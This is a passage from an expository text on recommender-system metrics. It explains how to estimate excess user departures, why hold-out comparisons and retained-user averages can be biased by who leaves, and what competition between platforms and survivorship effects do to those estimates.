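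Penalizing only excess departures avoids both faults in principle. The app lost 4,000 light readers, of whom 1,000 would have left anyway, so the penalty counts only the other 3,000. This rule lets the feed keep readers through good service and gives it no reason to keep the 1,000. However, it doesn't discourage the feed from keeping readers through compulsive habits, because readers who stay for that reason don't add to the departures. A designer who objects to this needs a separate penalty and has to decide which reasons for staying are acceptable.

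### What counts as a normal departure

In the notation of Hashimoto and colleagues, the excess departures from group $k$ in one round are

$$\lambda_k\,\big[\nu(\mathcal R_k^{\text{def}})-\nu(\mathcal R_k)\big],$$

where $\mathcal R_k^{\text{def}}$ is the loss the group would have under the default feed. The retention function $\nu$ also has to allow for people who leave for outside reasons. In the simulation with two groups, $\nu$ equals one when the loss is zero, so a perfect system keeps everyone for ever. With that function, an operator who fitted the model to real departures would blame the feed for every reader who emigrated.

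A hold-out group with the default feed gives a better estimate of the normal departure rate than a comparison between listener groups. On the music platform, a quarter of the listeners who preferred popular items left, compared with half of the niche listeners. The difference may not be the system's effect, because niche listeners may have a higher normal rate and the system may also have driven away some of the listeners who preferred popular items.

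Even then, the estimate is a net figure. If the feed kept 500 light readers who would otherwise have left, it must have driven away 3,500 to produce an excess of 3,000. The operator can't tell from the totals which individuals left because of the feed.

Departures can also look normal for a while before a group collapses. Shashidhar and colleagues model two classes of users who become more likely to return after a good recommendation and less likely after a bad one. The niche class starts to leave when the majority's share of the population exceeds a threshold, which changes as return rates change. In one of their simulations, the two classes were equally large and the threshold began at 53.2%, so both classes initially returned more often, and an early comparison would have found no excess departures. The threshold then fell to 49%, and the niche class left entirely.

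Competition creates a further difficulty. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) divides each user's choice into an exogenous part and a quality-driven part. With probability $\tau$, the user goes to the platform they already prefer, out of habit or brand loyalty. Otherwise, they go to whichever platform makes the best predictions for them. This looks like the split a novelty penalty needs, since only the quality-driven part responds to the system.

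However, Narang and colleagues show that when $\tau$ is at least one half, a market can settle into a state where each platform predicts best for exactly the people who already prefer it. Loyal and quality-driven users then make the same choices. The logs look the same whether $\tau$ is 0.6 or 0.9, so an operator can't tell from them how many people would leave if the service got worse. To find out, the operator would have to change the quality for some users and see who leaves.

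The number of newcomers may not be exogenous either. Krueger and colleagues point out that once hard-to-predict users have left, new visitors find an artificially uniform community, which may put them off. If a light reader tries the news app, sees only arguments about the election and never signs up, the feed has influenced the mix of users, but a rule that counts only excess departures does not capture this.

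### Measuring only the readers who stay

Departures also distort the estimate of how the feed changes people's habits, since operators usually have data only on current users. Suppose half of the 10,000 light readers spend 4% of their time on politics and the other half spend 16%. If everyone in the 4% half leaves, the average for light readers rises from 10% to 16%. The operator would record a six-point rise within the group, although nobody's habits have changed.

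Comparing each remaining reader with their own earlier habits corrects this error but omits those who have left. Suppose promotion raises the share of politics by 30 points for 20 out of 100 readers and has no effect on the other 80. The 20 then leave for a specialist political site. The average effect across all 100 readers is six points, but the average among those who stayed is zero. A penalty based on remaining readers would be zero, and would have been higher if the 20 had stayed, so it gives the feed an incentive to lose the readers it has changed most.

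The bias can also go the other way. Suppose promotion raises political reading by 10 points for 60 readers but makes the other 40 so tired of politics that they cut their political reading by 5 points and leave. The average effect across all 100 readers is an increase of 4 points, but the readers who remain show an increase of 10.

For the same reason, a system can seem to perform better than it does. Narang and colleagues prove that a platform can make perfect predictions for the users it observes while its average loss over the whole population is arbitrarily high, even when a much better model for everyone exists. They call this the overspecialization trap, because the platform can't learn to serve people it never sees. Saig and Rosenfeld raise a related question about fairness. A system may now serve all its groups equally well because the groups it served badly have left.

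Narang and colleagues' remedy is to train partly on other platforms' predictions for people who don't use the system. They prove that this limits the loss over the whole population if the other platforms are informative enough, for instance if one is a known market leader. A penalty similarly needs information from outside the app, such as a survey of former readers or a panel that records what people read everywhere.

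A randomized hold-out leaves the bias in place if the operator compares only the readers who remain. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but if promotion drives away readers who dislike politics, the remaining readers in the promoted group will be more interested in politics than those in the hold-out. The operator should compare the full groups as originally assigned, including readers who have left.

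This can be difficult when former readers are hard to reach. Suppose a tenth of a group is missing and the rest spend an average of 35% of their reading time on politics. The missing readers could be spending anywhere from none to all of theirs on it, so the true average lies between 31.5% and 41.5%. This ten-point range is nearly as wide as the 11-point effect the operator is trying to measure. At least 4,000 of the news app's 15,000 original readers have left, and if the operator can't reach any of them, the range is about 27 points wide.
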